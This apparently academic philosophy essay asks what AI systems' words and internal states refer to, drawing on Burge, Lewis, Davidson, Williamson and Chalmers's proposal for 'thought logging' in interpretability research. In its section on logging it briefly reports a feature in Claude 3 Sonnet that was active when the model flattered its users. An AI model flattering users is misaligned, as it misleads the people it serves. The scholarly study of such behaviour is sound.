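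The argument from encoding is weaker than it looks. A transformer starts with the same numbers for each occurrence of a token, but its attention heads then draw on the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" after "fruit" can differ from those after "cricket". The kind of internal difference the argument's proponents ask for may therefore exist. They could still reply that both states are about patterns of tokens, not animals.

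Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. They use the example against Lederman and Mahowald's proposal that models are causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible. But anyone who accepts Burge's conclusion can reply that two models with identical weights could use the same words to refer to different things, as the two patients did.

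The dispute is then about whether a model can have the weak intention. Kripke required a borrower of a name to intend to keep its reference, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that Putnam required something similar for words such as "elm". The paper also calls for more experiments on whether models can meet these conditions. The test with mycologists and six-year-olds would be relevant if an implicit intention to defer depends on how a speaker treats correction. If the intention requires consciousness or goals of one's own, as some philosophers think, the test would show much less.

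### Words and unnamed features

Even if a language model's word "poisonous" inherits its reference from human speakers, the activations inside the model do not automatically inherit theirs, because no earlier speakers used them. When a safety team finds a direction that is active on deceptive passages and names it "deception", the name refers to deception because it is the team's English word. Renaming the direction would not change what it represents, and mycologists or linguists cannot correct how the model uses it.

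An internal state can prompt a word without sharing its referent, which is a problem for the proposal that the state inherits its reference from the word. Burge's patient said "arthritis" because his leg ached, but the state that registered the ache did not come to represent arthritis as a result. Similarly, a model that accepts photographs might use "poisonous" to refer to toxicity while the state that triggers the word tracks red mushroom caps. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the related objection that inherited reference does not explain what organisation inside the model lets that reference guide its behaviour.

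The company chose the English word on the mushroom classifier's screen, much as a manufacturer prints "fuel" beside a gauge. The network did not learn it as an English word. If the company's use of English fixes the reference, "poisonous" refers to toxicity, and the label on the deadly white mushroom is false. That would justify a complaint against the company, but we still would not know what the network's own concept refers to.

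### Natural properties

Experts can pass on a reference only if their own words already have one. We can define a mushroom as "toxish" if somebody examines it before the year 2100 and it is toxic, or if nobody does and it is harmless. If mycologists had meant "toxish" by "poisonous", they would still have called the same mushrooms poisonous. Asking other experts does not help, because their verdicts fit both properties too.

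David Lewis proposed, as he did for plus and quus, that reference depends partly on how people use a word and partly on how eligible each candidate is to be its referent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* explains that he measured eligibility by naturalness, which comes in degrees. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, contrast being negatively charged with the less natural property of being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. Lewis thought that the most natural properties were those of fundamental physics, and that others were less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. The definition of toxish contains everything in the definition of toxic plus a clause about dates, so toxish is less natural and, on this account, "poisonous" refers to toxicity.

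A natural property may also be a better candidate for the referent than an unnatural one that fits the model's verdicts slightly better, in which case some of those verdicts are mistaken. Suppose a language model gives verdicts on 1,000 described mushrooms. The verdicts match toxicity except for three unrelated slips and forty deadly white species, which the model always calls harmless. Suppose also that each candidate loses one point for every verdict that would be wrong if it were the referent, and k points for every exception in its definition.

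| Candidate referent | Points lost | If k = 2 | If k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Toxic, except for the white species | 3 + k | 5 | 53 |
| Toxic, except for the white species and the three others | 4k | 8 | 200 |

The referent is the candidate that loses the fewest points. With k at 2, the three slips are mistakes, but the white species fall outside the concept. With k at 50, all 43 verdicts are mistakes. A small weight on naturalness is enough to make scattered oddities count as errors, but a systematic bias counts as error only if the weight is large. Lewis did not say how much weight naturalness should have.

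Toxicity is not very natural by Lewis's own standard either. Some toxic mushrooms destroy the liver and others affect the nerves, and they are grouped together because they harm humans. A definition of toxicity in the terms of physics would have to describe the human body, so it could be far longer than a definition of a pattern of brightness in a photograph. If so, naturalness might favour the brightness pattern over toxicity, the property that the company and its customers care about.

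Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, discusses several ways to make the proposal more credible. One is to treat some large-scale properties as natural in their own right. Another, which he calls parochial eligibility, lets the standard depend on a particular point of view. That would help fix the referent of a concept like toxicity, but somebody has to specify whose point of view counts.

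Cappelen and Dever describe a stop-sign detector that, after training, responds to some structural property of photographs, which they call S. No person could grasp S, and there may be no way to describe it in a human language. By human standards, STOP SIGN is a far simpler category. If those standards help fix the reference, the detector's concept refers to stop signs, and the detector makes a mistake whenever noise added to a photograph, invisible to people, stops it from recognising one. But S is easy for the network to compute, and the network has no access to the traffic laws that make something a stop sign. If the relevant standard is what is simple for the network to compute, the concept might refer to S, and the detector would then label the altered photograph correctly.

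The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* reports that some philosophers think all talk of naturalness projects human concerns onto the world. Lewis's defenders can answer that every other theory needs something like naturalness. Annotators labelled mushrooms "poisonous" because they were toxic, but those mushrooms were also all toxish, so even a theory based on training history needs a reason to prefer toxicity. This is a good argument for using naturalness to rule out absurd candidates, but it helps much less in choosing between toxicity and having a red cap, because neither is absurd.

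Philosophers also disagree about how Lewis meant naturalness to affect meaning. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* gives four arguments against the usual interpretation of him. Lewis himself described naturalness as affecting meaning less directly, through what it is reasonable to believe. Someone who has seen many toxic red mushrooms has good reason to expect the next one to be toxic, but no reason to expect it to be toxish. An interpreter who assumes that people are reasonable will therefore take them to be thinking about toxicity.

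### Making sense of the whole system

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter much like Lewis's investigator of Karl, but Chalmers explains that Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to work from. Davidson and Lewis both thought the right interpretation was roughly the one on which the person's beliefs and actions made the most sense.

An interpreter weighs a verdict together with everything else a system does. Suppose a language model always classifies a certain white mushroom as "not poisonous", but its other answers describe liver failure in people who eat it and direct a user who has eaten one to hospital. The best interpretation is that the model's word "poisonous" refers to toxicity and its verdict is wrong, however often it repeats it. The mushroom classifier does almost nothing besides give verdicts, so an interpreter rarely has grounds to overrule them.

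An interpreter who simply maximises true beliefs can choose the wrong referent. In an example Cappelen and Dever borrow from Timothy Williamson, Alex thinks he can read people's characters in their faces. He looks at Bea, says "She is in front of me", and ascribes three traits to her, none of which she has. Ceres, who lives on the other side of the world, happens to have all three. "She" obviously refers to Bea, even though only one of Alex's four beliefs is then true, and three would be true if it referred to Ceres.

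Williamson explains this by arguing that interpreters should maximise the knowledge they attribute to the person they interpret. Alex knows that Bea is in front of him because he can see her, whereas his beliefs about the three traits would be true of Ceres only by luck. Cappelen and Dever change the principle for AI systems, so that interpreters should maximise their own knowledge instead. They argue that we attribute contents to these systems mainly to learn things ourselves.

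Suppose the mushroom classifier's labels match toxicity for 980 of 1,000 mushrooms in a forager's local wood. If the forager takes "poisonous" to refer to toxicity, he gets 980 true beliefs about something he could not judge by eye. Taking it to refer to red, warty caps may give him 1,000 true beliefs, but he could have formed those by looking at the mushrooms. As long as the classifier is reliable enough to give him knowledge, the principle favours toxicity as the referent, which makes the other 20 labels mistakes.

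In another wood, full of deadly white mushrooms, the labels might be too unreliable to give him any knowledge of toxicity. It would be strange if the concept changed its referent as he walked from one wood to the other. Cappelen and Dever can avoid this result because they use the principle to choose a general theory of reference, not a referent for each occasion. If the best general theory ties the concept to the property the annotators meant to mark, the labels in the second wood are still about toxicity, but many are false.

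Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people should interpret a chatbot's output in whatever way most benefits their knowledge. But they regard this as a useful pretence that gives the output only what they call ersatz meaning, and they see no reason to conclude that it really has the meaning that helps us. The objection is serious, because a convenient interpretation of tea leaves would not give them a meaning. Cappelen and Dever's best reply is that a trained network, unlike tea leaves, has causal connections with its subject, and that usefulness only helps us choose which of those connections matters.

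Cappelen and Dever doubt that it is simpler to drop reference and treat the detector's output only as evidence of a stop sign, because we would then need a reason to expect S and stop signs to occur together in new cases. They suspect that a good account of when the evidence is reliable would come close to a theory of content.

### A log of what a system thinks

In his paper on propositional interpretability, Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logging" program, which would take the facts about an AI system's workings, and perhaps its surroundings, and list its propositional attitudes as they changed. These are states, such as beliefs and goals, that concern a complete thought, for example that this mushroom is poisonous. During a game of chess, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move would probably win, and then the goal of making that move.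 To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, Chalmers also allows simpler states that play a similar role, which he thinks even a thermostat has.

Such a program needs principles for what each state is about, and Chalmers describes two that most theories of mental content use. The first, an information principle, is that a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. The second, a use principle, is that a state represents whatever the processing and behaviour it drives are directed at. The mushroom classifier's units for red, warty caps correlate with those caps, and their only effect is to produce a label. A similar state in a language model might lead to warnings, questions about symptoms and a poison centre's phone number. The use principle would then support interpreting the state as representing toxicity, even if it correlated best with red caps.

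Present methods are far from producing a complete log of a model's thoughts. In one experiment Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as though it had acquired a belief. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. Researchers also found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge, but other bridges could activate it. Another feature was active when the model flattered its users, but it may reflect a trait rather than a thought, because, as Chalmers points out, a system can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy.

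Chalmers suggests that a model that always gives the same wrong answer probably has a false belief. If its answer changes with the wording of the question, it may have no stable belief. A researcher can therefore use the log to overrule a stable verdict. But the researcher must know what the answer is about before calling it false, and that judgment depends on whether the two principles can settle what the answer is about.

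*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires could make equally good sense of the same system, at least if Chalmers's project belongs to the tradition of Quine and Davidson. A log of the system's beliefs and desires would then depend on choices the interpreter had already made. The abstract concludes that researchers must either give up this approach to content or justify much stricter constraints on interpretation.

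A simple calculation shows how deep the problem can go. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to keep a mushroom. Let p be the probability it gives to the mushroom's being toxic, u the value it puts on keeping a toxic one, and v the value of keeping a harmless one. If throwing the mushroom away has a value of 0, a rational agent keeps it when

p·u + (1 − p)·v > 0.

With p = 0.2, u = −100 and v = 10, the total is −20 + 8 = −12, so the agent throws the mushroom away. It does the same with p = 0.5, u = −40 and v = 16, because the total is still −20 + 8 = −12. The first interpretation describes an agent that thinks the mushroom is probably safe but greatly fears poison, and the second an agent that is less confident the mushroom is safe and less afraid of poison. An interpreter can make the same adjustment for every action, offsetting any change in a probability by changing the values that go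 with it. New evidence won't help decide between the interpretations if both agents agree about how strongly it supports each possibility, because they will go on making the same choices.

Both interpretations are about toxicity, however, so this ambiguity doesn't change the referent. The referent does depend on whether the agent throws away red mushrooms to protect people from toxins or just to get rid of red things. The researcher can help settle this by observing what the agent does with a tomato, or with a white mushroom and a warning about its toxins.

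Chalmers can also use facts about internal mechanisms, which Davidson's interpreter lacked. These will exclude some interpretations that fit the behaviour, though Méloux and colleagues' experiments give little reason to expect that only one will remain. A log could still be useful if the entries that a safety team cared about were the same under all of the remaining interpretations.

### Contents that match no human concept

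An interpreter has to describe a system's contents in words she understands, but such words may not exist. Cappelen and Dever imagine a community in which people have begun to die younger for reasons nobody can find. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else. It finds a pattern and classifies some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances of it. The cause might be an undiscovered disease, which people could easily name. It might also cut across categories such as disease and violence, so that people would struggle to say even what sort of thing the system had found. Cappelen and Dever call such contents alien.

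A system that writes in English might still use our words to express categories we don't share. Davidson held that an interpreter could translate any speaker, because she could recognise behaviour as speech only by finding beliefs and desires that she could largely share. Cappelen and Dever reply that she might recognise that a system was sorting things intelligently and still have no category that matched its own. The system might also lack beliefs and desires, in which case her method would not apply.

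Alien contents are a problem for two of the proposals about reference. If eligibility depends on human standards, a system's concept can never refer to an alien property when a familiar one fits nearly as well. And an interpreter who maximises her own knowledge has little reason to attribute a content she cannot understand. Lewis's original proposal does better here, because a property can be natural without anybody having a word for it, as electric charge was before physicists discovered it.

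Cappelen and Dever do not accept that every odd state has an alien content. For example, we should reject the claim that a pet rock is telling us it is snowing by where its quartz crystals lie, because their position cannot explain why the supposed message would be true in some circumstances and false in others. For a claim about a network to be more credible, its supporters would have to show that the content played some of the roles contents normally play, such as helping to explain what the system does or whether it does it well.

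The nearest human concept might be good enough, since two speakers can communicate even if they understand a name slightly differently. Or people might adopt the system's alien concept. They could stipulate that "gloobish" means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes", but Cappelen and Dever think this adds nothing to what we could already say by mentioning the system. Cappelen and Dever would prefer "gloobish" to refer directly to the property. Our deference to the system would then fix the reference without being part of the meaning. But they are unsure whether people can defer to a machine, since deference may involve respecting somebody who knows more.

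If people can defer to the system, a doctor who calls a patient gloobish when its light stays off will usually be misapplying the word, as Burge's patient misapplied "arthritis", and the system will be in the position of the doctor who corrected him. But the system might misapply its own concept, perhaps because of a fault in the records. The doctors could recognize such a mistake only if they knew which property the concept picks out, and they can't learn that by deferring to the system.
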